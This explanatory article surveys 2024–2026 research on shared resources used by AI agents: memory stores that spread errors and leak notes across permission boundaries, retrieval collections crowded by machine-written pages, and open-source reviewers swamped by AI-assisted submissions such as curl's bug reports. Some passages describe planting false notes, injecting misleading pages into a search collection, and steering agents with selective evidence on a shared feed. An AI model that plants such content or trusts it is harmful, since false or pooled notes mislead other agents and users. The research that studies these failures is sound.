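A note in a shared memory stays until somebody deletes it, while text in a context window usually lasts for one session. An agent can therefore save the others work by recording what it discovers, but any mistakes it records also remain after its task ends.

A typical store works as follows:

1. An agent writes a note, such as "Acme's contract renews on 1 March".
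2. The store turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It saves this with details such as the writer, the time and who may read the note.
3. Later, another agent searches for "Acme renewal date". The store compares the query's embedding with those of its notes and returns the closest matches, up to a fixed number.
4. The software adds those notes to the agent's context window, and the agent acts on them.

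None of these steps checks whether the note is true, so a false note about Acme's renewal date matches the query as well as a true one.

### One wrong note

Suppose Acme's contract renews on 1 May, but on Monday a sales agent misreads a draft and records the date as 1 March. On Tuesday, a billing agent retrieves the note, schedules an invoice and records "Acme invoice set for 1 March renewal". On Wednesday, a planning agent finds both notes, takes the second as confirmation of the first, and writes a summary that lists Acme among the March renewals. On Thursday, a person notices the mistake and deletes Monday's note.

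An agent that searches on Friday still finds two notes that agree. They look like independent evidence, although both come from the same misreading. The deletion also removed the only note that could have led the agent back to the draft.

Memory systems seem to be very bad at this kind of clean-up. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes a test by Jung and colleagues of whether a change to one entry reaches the entries that depend on it. Scores were 3% on one type of task and 1% on another. The survey also cites Kwon's finding that a memory that keeps an outdated conclusion but loses its source is worse than an empty one, because the agent trusts the conclusion and cannot correct it.

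### Agents repeat the errors they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm an agent's own bad notes do. Of the three agents tested, one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent started with 100 to 180 worked examples and could save its own answers as further examples. The table shows success rates under four rules for what to save.

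| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse when they saved every answer than when they saved none. The researchers found that the more a new task resembles one in memory, the more closely the agent's answer resembles the saved answer. If that answer was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and save it again. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the driving agent's saved answers with correct ones but let it retrieve the same examples. The agent immediately did better than it had with its own answers, and the gap grew over time under the two looser rules for saving answers.

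Even a poor filter can help a lot. When a language model judged which new examples to keep, the health-records agent saved about 1,780 of them but answered only about 750 of its 2,392 tasks correctly, so more than half of the saved examples must have been wrong. Its accuracy was still more than twice what it was when it saved everything. But the same kind of filter made the driving agent perform worse than it did with no new examples. The strict check is a best case because it compared each answer with the known correct one, which an agent at work doesn't have.

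Whether deleting examples helps also depends on how well results are judged. Xiong and colleagues tested two rules, one deleting examples the agent has rarely retrieved recently and the other deleting examples that have led to poor results. Under the strict check, the two rules together cut the health-records store from 1,012 examples to 248 and raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. The published formula deletes only examples that fail both tests, but the combined rules left smaller stores than either rule alone, so the software probably deleted examples that failed either test. When a language model judged the results, deleting examples linked to poor results cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below its score with no new examples.

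Each agent in these experiments had its own memory. In a shared store, more readers can copy an error, but more might also notice it. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

Summarising notes doesn't reliably remove the errors either. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which a language model kept condensing an agent's memory. The memory helped at first, but as the rewriting continued, the agent did worse than it did with no memory.

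### Four failures and a service meant to prevent them

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, name four ways in which a memory shared by a fleet, or group of agents, can fail:

- Unauthorised leakage: an agent retrieves a note that it has no permission to read, as when a support agent finds billing notes meant for finance.
- Stale propagation: an update doesn't reach the other agents, so one of them ships a parcel to a customer's old address.
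- Contradiction persistence: two incompatible notes both stay in use, and a reader has no principled way to choose between them.
- Provenance collapse: a reader can't trace a note to its writer, source or date. This is what happened to the Acme summary.

The proposed remedy is MemClaw, a commercial memory service. It records each note's writer, fleet, permitted readers and status, and links the note to any older note it replaces. A writer can also attach a structured fact, such as "billing service / region / Frankfurt", which lets the service detect when two notes give different values for the same thing.

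The researchers tested the live service on 30 May 2026 with ArgusFleet, a test program they also built. They acknowledge this isn't an independent audit. They used a single customer account and didn't compare MemClaw with any other memory system.

The leakage test had 24 agents in four fleets. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its whole fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to obtain all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The rules allowed 28 of these and forbade the other 164.

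Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden attempts (44%) and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 allowed ones. Margalit and colleagues conclude that search applied the fleet restriction only partly, and they attribute the four misses to ranking. A simpler explanation, which fits both numbers exactly, is that search ignored the fleet restriction and showed private secrets to nobody. The 18 agents outside each of the four fleets would then have seen that fleet's secret, producing 72 leaks, and the four owners of private secrets would have missed their own. But in a later test, agents from other fleets searched for 40 fleet-only facts and found none in 80 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation.

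An agent that knows a note's identifier can also fetch it without searching. An agent with a low trust level fetched another fleet's note this way, against MemClaw's rules. The service had identified the agent but checked only that the agent and the note belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this the next day, and in a retest all 36 forbidden fetches failed. The fix and the retest did not cover search.

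**Provenance.** ArgusFleet wrote 50 chains of four notes, each derived from the one before, and then traced each chain back from its last note. All 50 were complete and named the right writers, and a typical step took 0.29 seconds. The result shows that MemClaw keeps the links it receives, but the test program supplied every link, and working agents may forget to. Cleaning up after the Acme note would also require tracing forward to everything derived from it, which the test didn't cover.

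When an agent wrote a new fact to the memory store, agents in its fleet found it in 117 of 120 attempts. The researchers think similar facts crowded out the other three. In a separate test of eight facts, each appeared in the first search after the write had finished. The delay comes during the write, which typically took 1.8 seconds. When many agents wrote at once, the slowest 1% of writes took about 19 seconds or more.

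The researchers wrote 200 pairs of conflicting notes. The service rejected 206 of the 400 notes as near-duplicates before checking for contradictions, and it accepted both notes in only 90 pairs. In all 90, it marked the older note as outdated within about six seconds. Across all 200 pairs, it detected 49% of the contradictions.

A correction often looks like a duplicate. "The billing service runs in Frankfurt" and "The billing service runs in Dublin" differ by one word, so a filter that blocks near-copies can block the correction and keep the outdated note. The researchers acknowledge that repetitive test sentences caused some of the rejections. They propose checking for contradictions first, or loosening the filter for notes with structured facts.

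They also report that none of the 200 pairs produced a stale read. But they count a stale read only when a search returns two current notes about the same fact. If the service rejects the correction, the search returns only the outdated note, and the pair counts as a success.

### Two agents and one entry

Agents can also damage a memory in which every note is correct, through what programmers call a lost update. Suppose two agents read the shared entry "Open tasks: A, B" at the same time. The first adds C and saves "A, B, C". The second then adds D and saves "A, B, D", which erases task C. Neither agent gets an error message.

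Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced such a loss in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Other systems may have the same fault. According to *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents' shared state, widely used memory systems such as Letta, Zep and Mem0 assume that each item has only one writer.

A related fault, which Khan calls stale generation, occurs when an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed. If the first agent reads an entry at time r, the second changes it at time w, and the first saves its own result at time s, the fault requires

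r < w < s,

with the second agent's value differing from the one the first agent read. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June. While it drafts the booking, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the wrong day. Databases face the same problem, but a database transaction is usually brief, while a model may spend seconds or minutes between reading and writing.

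*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) noted in March that nobody had formally defined consistency for memories shared by agents. Khan's June study defines four consistency faults mathematically and uses software to check proofs that particular safeguards prevent them. Ding and colleagues describe the study as the first formal consistency hierarchy for such systems.

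How often stale generation occurs depends on how the agents divide their work. Khan ran three workflows with GPT-4o, each for 100 sessions. Stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions when a planner and an executor took turns, and in 35% when three agents handled a support ticket. It occurred in every session when an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either changed it. Khan designed the workflows to cover this range, so the figures don't measure how common stale generation is in practice. It never occurred in 600 existing records of multi-agent systems, but few of those systems had agents reading and changing the same entries.

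The fault also doesn't always change an agent's decision. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and checked whether they decided differently. The reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, and an engineer did in 18 of 33. The editor changed its decision in none of 100 cases, because its text didn't depend on what it had read.

One remedy is a lock on the entry, like the one that protected a shared budget. In the support-ticket workflow, locking raised costs by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because agents had to wait and retry. It added little to costs in the other two workflows.

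The other remedy lets agents work freely until they save. The store then checks whether anything the agent read has changed in the meantime. If it has, the store rejects the result, and the agent has to read the new version and redo its work. In a test with heavy competition for the same entries, this added about 1.08% to token use for each 1% of attempts rejected, so rejecting one attempt in ten raises token use by about 11%.

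This check ran only when an agent saved something, so it missed the fault in the 3% of support-ticket sessions where an agent read the old ticket and passed its decision on without writing to the store. The check also can't detect a new note that the agent never read. If two agents add conflicting notes about Acme's renewal date, neither has changed anything the other read, so the store has to find the contradiction afterwards, as MemClaw tries to do.

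### Notes that have to prove useful

In *CoMem*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to keep bad notes out of the shared store. They call the gradual decline of such a store "memory pollution", in which untested notes pile up and agents with different roles lose their specialisms because they all learn from the same mixture of notes.

CoMem gives each agent a private memory and adds a common pool that all agents can read. After each task, a language model turns the agent's record of its work into a few short lessons and saves them privately. A lesson moves to the pool if it meets two conditions:

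- the agent has used it in at least three tasks;
- the average score on those tasks is at least as high as the running average for all tasks.

The software deletes a private lesson that goes unused for more than five or six tasks in a row, depending on the type of task. Lessons in the pool have to keep performing. Each has a score S out of 100, which the software updates after every task that uses the lesson:

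new S = 0.5 × old S + 0.5 × 100 × U.

U runs from 0 to 1. Half of it comes from the result of the task and half from language models' ratings of the lesson. The software removes a lesson whose score stays below about 30. A lesson that starts at 80 and receives a U of 0.2 three times falls to 50, then 35, then 27.5.

The researchers added CoMem and six other memory designs to four existing multi-agent systems, all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested them on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, and PDDL, a set of planning puzzles. The table shows success rates, in per cent, with CoMem, with no memory, and with G-Memory, a design in which all agents share one memory.

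| System | ALFWorld, no memory | G-Memory | CoMem | PDDL, no memory | G-Memory | CoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 79.1 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| DyLAN | 80.6 | 71.6 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 69.5 |
| MacNet | 79.9 | 84.3 | 89.6 | 60.8 | 57.1 | 70.2 |
| CARD | 84.3 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 70.0 | 56.6 | 72.7 |

G-Memory did worse than no memory in five of the eight comparisons. CoMem did better than no memory in all eight, by an average of 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 4.7 on PDDL, and had the best result of any design in six. In the other two, CoMem lost narrowly. With CARD on ALFWorld, G-Memory beat it, apparently by a single task, since the percentages fit a set of 134 tasks. With DyLAN on PDDL, a design based on earlier "generative agents" scored 70.3% to CoMem's 69.5%.

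The results are less clear about why CoMem works. Yu and colleagues also ran it with only the private memories or only the pool, in two of the four systems. In six of the eight tests, the agents did worse than with no memory. With AutoGen on PDDL, for example, they solved 62.4% with private memories alone and 65.1% with the pool alone, against 69.5% without memory. No other agent could have polluted the private memories, so sharing can't be the only cause of harm. The pool-only version also skipped the admission test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CoMem's gain comes from strict admission and how much from having two sources of lessons.

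CoMem's advantage over G-Memory can also depend on the exact value of one setting. With AutoGen on PDDL, CoMem scored 74.4% when it deleted private lessons that had gone unused for five tasks. The researchers tried five other limits, from three tasks to eight, and CoMem scored between 66.2% and 71.6%, below G-Memory's 72.1%. They appear to have chosen the five-task limit on the same puzzles they used for the main results, which tends to inflate the method's score.

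### What strict admission keeps out

A rule that demands repeated success works against lessons that agents seldom need. Suppose a lesson is relevant to a fraction q of tasks, at random, and CoMem deletes it after its sixth unused task in a row. The agent must then use it within six tasks, three times over, before it can qualify for the pool. The chance of that is

(1 − (1 − q)⁶)³.

A lesson's chance of surviving under this rule is about 95% if it applies to half of all tasks, 10% if it applies to a tenth, and 0.15% if it applies to a fiftieth. A note on how to recover a damaged database may be the most valuable one in the store, but the rule would almost certainly remove it before anyone needed it twice.

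The second condition has a similar bias because it measures how well tasks went, not how much the lesson improved them. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of all tasks but at only 20% of one difficult kind. A lesson that raises this to 50% is very useful, yet the pool would usually reject it because 50% is below the average. A useless lesson about a task that agents complete 90% of the time would usually pass. A fairer test would compare similar tasks with and without the lesson, but collecting enough examples of rare tasks could take a long time.

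Loosening the rule for rare notes lets in more wrong ones, as the experiments with saved answers showed. One compromise is to move unproven notes to an archive that agents search only when the main store has no answer. Each archived note would need its source and a warning that nobody has confirmed it. This keeps the database instructions available without letting every untested note influence routine work. Provenance records and admission checks also help against people who plant false notes.

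Strict admission can also discourage contributions when agents work for different principals. If writing and checking a note costs 2 cents, and an admitted note later saves the writer's principal 5 cents, the note is worth submitting only if its chance of admission is above 40%. This calculation leaves out savings for other principals, so the writer may withhold a note that would benefit the group.

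CoMem gives agents another reason not to share lessons, because a lesson leaves its writer's private memory when it moves to the pool. If the lesson then does badly for agents with other roles, CoMem may delete it, and the writer loses a lesson that worked well for its own tasks. Letting writers keep a private copy would remove that risk but create some duplication. In these experiments the software saved and promoted lessons automatically, so the agents could not withhold any.

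## A document collection that fills with machine-written text

The notes in a shared memory come from a known group of agents, but a searchable document collection often includes text from strangers, and anybody can add to the largest one, the public web. An agent searches such a collection much as it searches a shared memory. A ranker scores the documents against the agent's query, and only the top few, perhaps five or ten, reach the context window. The agent then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

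A neural ranker compares embeddings, as a memory store does. A keyword ranker uses an index of the words in each document. The usual keyword ranker, BM25, favours documents that repeat the query's words, especially its rare words. Some systems then have a language model re-sort the best candidates.

### Six pages for five places

Suppose a town moves its recycling collection from Tuesday to Thursday. The council's page gives the new day, but five articles that copied the old page still give Tuesday. If an agent's search returns only five pages and the articles rank highest, the agent answers "Tuesday". The search misses the council's page because the articles fill all five places, even though nobody has deleted the page and reading it doesn't use it up.

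Similar pages are especially likely to crowd out another page. Suppose each of the five articles has an even chance of ranking above the council's page. If their ranks were unrelated, all five would outrank it in only one search in 32. But near-copies get nearly the same score, so they tend to rank above or below the council's page together, and that page could be missing from the results of up to half of all searches.

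The articles could do harm even if they were true. If five reviews of the same restaurant fill the results, the agent never learns about the other restaurants in town. If five articles repeat a single report and the agent treats them as separate reports, it will be too confident in what they say. False content, loss of variety and loss of independent sources can each occur without the others, and an accuracy test may detect only the false content.

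### Agents that publish what other agents read

Agents can fill a collection with machine-written text through a loop. One agent answers a question from the pages it finds, and someone publishes the answer as an article. A search engine indexes the article, another agent uses it to answer a question, and someone publishes that answer. *Spiral of Silence* (2024), an early simulation of this loop, started with human-written documents and added models' answers to the index each round. The machine-written text consistently ranked above the human-written text.

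*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a newer experiment on how machine-written pages affect the answers. The researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with checked answers, and fetched ten pages for each from Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining a random selection of the original ten. The researchers added one of these pages per round and compared two rankers, BM25 and a language model.

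| Ranker | Machine-written share of pages | Share of the top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| Language model | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
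| Language model | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

The original pages lost most of their places because the new pages outnumbered them. At the start, the ten originals filled all ten places. By the end, there were 20 new pages as well, and a random draw would have left the originals an average of 3.3 places. They kept about two. Being outnumbered therefore accounts for 6.7 of the lost places, and the rankers' preference for the new pages accounts for about 1.4. Part of that preference came from the experiment's design, because the model was instructed to write like a search-optimisation specialist and to use rare keywords from the original pages.

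Accuracy held up because the new pages contained the right answer more often. A judge model found it in 66.8% of the new pages and 51.7% of the originals. This makes sense because a page that combines several sources has more chances to include the answer.

Yu, Kim and Kim call this state "deceptively healthy" and argue that the diversity of sources has collapsed. But they measured the machine-written share, not diversity. Each new page drew on several originals, so the top ten might have covered as many facts as before. The risk comes later, if an original page corrects a mistake, because the pages that copied the mistake stay wrong and still take up places in the top ten.

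### When the added pages are false

In a separate run, the same researchers added misleading pages. A model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. With BM25, these pages made up 14% of the top ten results when they were a third of the collection, 24% when they were half and 19% when they were two thirds. With the language-model ranker, they stayed below 0.1%. With either ranker, the answering model rarely cited them.

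With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, and the researchers conclude that false pages damage answers. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy with the language-model ranker also moved between 66.6% and 69.0%, although almost no false pages reached the top ten. Chance alone could explain a drop of about the size seen with BM25.

The language-model ranker's success is also hard to interpret. Only the accurate pages contained keywords from the originals, so the ranker may have rejected the false pages as irrelevant rather than as false. It might do much worse with the five recycling articles, which are sensible and relevant but out of date.

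### Ten answers that become the same answer

A document collection can lose variety even when none of its pages is false. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran the loop 1,528 times, mostly with comparison questions, such as who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from a set of web pages. It then turned one answer into an article, which either replaced one of the pages or joined a pool that the next round searched. In a harsher version, new articles replaced all the pages at once.

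They call a comparison question "collapsed" when all ten answers name exactly the same things. For other questions, every pair of answers they sampled had to be paraphrases of each other. By these definitions, 79.6% of the simulations ended in collapse. The table shows some of the results for comparison questions.

| Method | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
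| Replace one page per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace one page per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| Replace one page per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 1.7% | 91.7% |
| Add to a searched pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2.0% | 77.2% |
| Add to a searched pool | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7.0% | 73.9% |

Random sampling alone causes some loss of variety. One streamer appeared in two of the first ten answers. If someone picks one of those answers at random and publishes it as a new article, there is an 80% chance that it omits him, which makes him less likely to appear in the next ten answers. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. In nine repeat runs of the same question, a different set of names remained each time, so the final list depended partly on chance.

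The models also favoured their own articles, citing 38.9% of them, compared with 9.4% of other machine-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. Their own articles answered the question more directly, but even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own almost three times as often. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the models preferred the style of their own articles or agreed with the content. In the version that replaced one page per round, a single article written by the model itself raised the share of collapsed questions from about 3% to 23%.

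The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so collapse doesn't mean that the answers got worse. When a question has one right answer, ten identical answers are ideal. But a user who asks about the best streamers and gets a narrow list can't tell that earlier answers named other people.

The simulation also feeds a model's output back to it more directly than the web does. The same model reads its own answer to the same question, and nobody else publishes anything in the meantime. Druck and Smith cite a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models that shared a database grew more alike, so mixing models may not prevent the loss. Druck and Smith's employer, Graphite, tracks how AI systems answer questions that marketers care about, which may explain why they chose so many product comparisons.

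### One report counted five times

The third kind of damage affects how sure an agent should be. Suppose articles of a certain type give the right collection day three times as often as the wrong one, and the agent initially considers Tuesday and Thursday equally likely. One article that gives Tuesday should make it 75% sure of Tuesday. Three such articles whose writers each checked the day independently would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, making it 96% sure. If the second and third articles only reword the first, the agent should stay at 75%.

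Language models recognise copies only some of the time. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models give exact repetitions much less weight than new messages. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes earlier tests with conflicting results. In one, exact copies did not affect whether answers were correct. In another, repetition from one source swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources.

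Paraphrases seem to be a greater danger than exact copies. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetition can outweigh more varied evidence. Agents that publish answers produce paraphrases, so the loop supplies the kind of repetition that models are worse at discounting.

Asking several agents doesn't help if they all read the same pages, because a vote corrects mistakes that agents make separately, not one they all share. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed whose evidence was true but suggested an unverified conclusion. They accepted the resulting rumour more than half the time, whether the majority decided or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

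*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that an instruction to count copies only once can also weaken evidence that isn't a copy. It cites earlier work in which statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, or only one to three percentage points for an undecided agent.

### Whether rankers prefer machine-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural rankers placed machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Researchers called this "source bias" and suspected that rankers give higher scores to predictable wording, which language models tend to produce. If all neural rankers had this bias, machine-written pages would have an advantage in every search that used a neural ranker.

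Later studies confirm that one common type of ranker prefers machine-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural rankers on 14 collections that contained both versions of each passage. The five rankers trained on examples that people had marked as relevant favoured machine-written text in all 70 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 61. The other eight gave mixed results, and one of them favoured human-written text in 13 of the 14 collections.

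The cause appears to be the training examples. The passages that people had marked as relevant were more fluent than the rest and used slightly more specific words, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same ways. A ranker can therefore learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. For one ranker, the share of the top five places on MS MARCO that went to human-written text, with higher places weighted more heavily, fell from 64% before this training to 51% afterwards.

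In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) came to the same conclusion in separate tests on SciFact and Natural Questions, two of those 14 collections. Keyword rankers show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The preference found in 2024 therefore results from training and is not a general property of neural rankers.

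The preference is also fairly small. On five collections, the rankers trained on marked examples gave machine-written text an average of 55% to 58% of the top places, where equal treatment would give it half. Huang and colleagues reduced this excess by between a third and nine tenths by removing the part of each embedding that distinguishes machine-written from human-written text. To find that part, an operator needs pairs of passages of known origin. Changing the training examples also helped but made the search results less relevant. Neither correction would stop 20 new pages from outnumbering 10 old ones.

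### How the open web compares

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. The share ranged from 11.6% on websites with the strongest links from other sites to 27.5% on those with the weakest. Yu, Kim and Kim's final mixture, which was 67% machine-written, is far above the web average, though some topics may come close. Their 33% round is more realistic, and in it machine-written pages made up nearly half of the top ten without reducing accuracy.

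The web also seems to have lost variety before accuracy. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied 33 monthly samples of new websites. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were machine-written or machine-assisted. These sites resembled one another in meaning 33% more than other sites did. But the researchers found no statistically significant rise in false statements as the machine-written share grew. With so few monthly samples, they could have missed a small rise.

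How much machine-written text agents read depends on the question and the search engine. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four AI search engines 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the cited pages they could check were machine-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. Druck and Smith got a much higher figure for ChatGPT, 42.7% in June 2026. Most of their questions were product comparisons or similar queries, which businesses have good reason to publish articles about. They also used a different detector and counted pages with mixed human and machine authorship.

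AI search engines may find more machine-written text because they look beyond the best-known sites. Orland (2025), in *AI-powered search engines rely on “less popular” sources, researchers find*, reports that these engines often cited pages outside Google's first 100 results. The researchers want new tests that measure the diversity of sources, according to TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes, not Google's top links*. Such tests would need to do more than count websites, because many sites can carry rewrites of one article. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 59.1% of the cited sites appeared only once, but this doesn't establish that the content was varied.

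Laboratory collections leave out several things that could slow the loop on the real web, where search engines can use links and a site's reputation, people publish corrections, and companies remove spam. The experiments also keep the supply of original pages fixed, or let it shrink only as machine-written articles replace them, although in reality the supply depends on money. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) uses an economic model to show how AI answers can divert the visits that pay for new pages, until costly information is no longer worth publishing. This can happen even if every page and answer is accurate. The experiments can therefore show how crowding works, but not how fast the web will change.

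### Who should get the places

A search operator could label machine-written pages and rank them lower, but it has to identify them first. Pangram, the detector that Allaham and Diakopoulos used, did not flag 31.4% of articles from sites that journalists had linked to machine-written news, although people may have written some of those articles. If each of five machine-written pages has a 31.4% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is 85%. The detector would also pass an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's answer.

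Publishers could label their own pages, but a false label may influence a model as much as a true one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to a message even when nothing verifies the claim. Dolezal and colleagues favour cryptographic proof of human authorship, but publishers would have to adopt it. Even with perfect labels, an agent couldn't tell from the label whether a page is true. In Yu, Kim and Kim's first experiment, removing the machine-written pages would have removed the ones most likely to contain the right answer.

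A simpler method is to search only pages from before 2022. Hardly any of them were machine-written, so this would avoid nearly all such text. It works for a question about the Roman Empire but not for one about this week's recycling. It also needs trustworthy dates, because a publisher can put any date on a page. The date a web archive first saved the page is harder to fake, but it may be much later than the publication date.

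Removing near-duplicates would help most in the recycling example. If the software kept only one of the five articles, the council's page would move up to second and the agent would see that the two disagree. But the filter has to recognise paraphrases without treating a correction as a copy, the mistake that MemClaw's filter made with conflicting notes. Druck and Smith add that similar pages sometimes reflect real agreement. The software could record which source each article relied on, so that an agent can tell five separate checks from five versions of one report. Somebody would have to create that record when the article is written, because it is hard to reconstruct later.

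An operator could also reserve one or two of the five places for primary sources, such as the council's own page. Search operators can reallocate places quickly. Lawfare, citing the analytics company Promptwatch, reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to under 1% within a week in August 2026. The fall began on the day ChatGPT changed how it searches.

Deciding which pages are primary is difficult. A rule that favoured well-known institutions would find the council but miss a small dog-walking business, which is the best source for its own prices. Such businesses are mostly on the weakly linked sites where machine-written text is most common. The operator would have to decide for each question who is in a position to know, and many questions have no primary source online. Druck and Smith list filtering and more varied search results as possible remedies for collapse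 but tested neither, and reserved places have not been tested in the loop either.

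## Human attention: reviewers of AI-written contributions

Many remedies in the earlier sections depend on a person to check a note, test a tool or approve an action, and that person's attention is also a shared resource. It is especially scarce in open-source software, where anyone may read a program's code and propose a change. The maintainers who look after the program are often volunteers. They receive each proposal as a pull request, which they review and then merge into the program or close.

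In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) apply Hardin's argument to the review of AI-written contributions. The shared resource, like Hardin's pasture, is reviewer capacity, the time and expertise available to assess contributions. An hour spent reviewing one pull request is not available for the next. A project can turn strangers away, but it then also loses newcomers who might later become maintainers.

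AI tools have reduced the work of producing contributions much more than the work of judging them. A contributor can have a coding agent write a change in minutes, but the reviewer still has to work out what the change does, whether it is correct and whether it belongs in the project. The contributor may gain a reward or a better public profile, while the reviewer does most of the work. Baltes and colleagues describe one team that had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. Developers call low-quality AI-written contributions "AI slop".

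Accurate contributions can also overwhelm reviewers. Different people used the same AI tools, found the same bugs in the Linux kernel and reported them separately to its security mailing list. The list was private, so they could not see each other's reports. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

### Ten more in the queue every week

Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 submissions a week but 30 arrive, so the backlog grows by 10 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 100, and a new submission waits five weeks. After half a year it reaches 260, and the wait is 13 weeks.

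Poor submissions delay the good ones in the same review queue. Suppose a project used to receive ten submissions a week, six of them good, and its reviewer handled them all. If 20 more now arrive each week and all of them are poor, only six in 30 are good. Even if the reviewer doubles their pace to 20 reviews a week, taking submissions in order, they reach only four good ones, so the project accepts a third less good work than before.

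A quick way to spot poor submissions would stop the backlog from growing. If a full review takes two hours, a reviewer can do 20 in a 40-hour week. Suppose a five-minute look at each of the week's 30 submissions exposes half of the 24 poor ones. Those looks take two and a half hours and full reviews of the remaining 18 take 36, so the reviewer finishes within the week. But AI-written text and code often look competent, so a brief look exposes fewer of the poor submissions.

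So far this is only congestion, but a tired volunteer may also review fewer submissions or quit. If the reviewer cuts back to 15 submissions a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week instead of 10, which gives the reviewer another reason to quit.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In April 2019, the project began paying people who reported security vulnerabilities, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by its maintainer Daniel Stenberg, reports that the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. It ended on 31 January 2026.

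Stenberg writes that the decline began in late 2024 and accelerated in 2025. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but from the start of 2025 fewer than 5% did. The team therefore had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, up from fewer than seven.

AI was only part of his explanation. He also thought that people were writing worse reports, that some exaggerated what they had found and didn't help to fix it, and that earlier researchers might already have found the easy bugs. A report can be useful without identifying a vulnerability. In a newsletter two weeks before the programme ended, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, described seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability, and handling them took "a good while".

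As far as these accounts show, people sent the reports, and the AI tools only helped find or describe the supposed faults. Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that quotes the trade press.

A bounty makes weak reports worth sending. If a vulnerability pays $500 and a report has a 5% chance of being right, sending it is worth $25 on average, which is more than enough to justify ten minutes' work with a chatbot. A $30 fee would deter that sender but not a researcher whose report has a 50% chance of being right and is worth $250. Stenberg rejected a fee because international payments and refunds would create work and the fee would deter some people with real findings. He removed the reward instead, and the project continued to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent slop.

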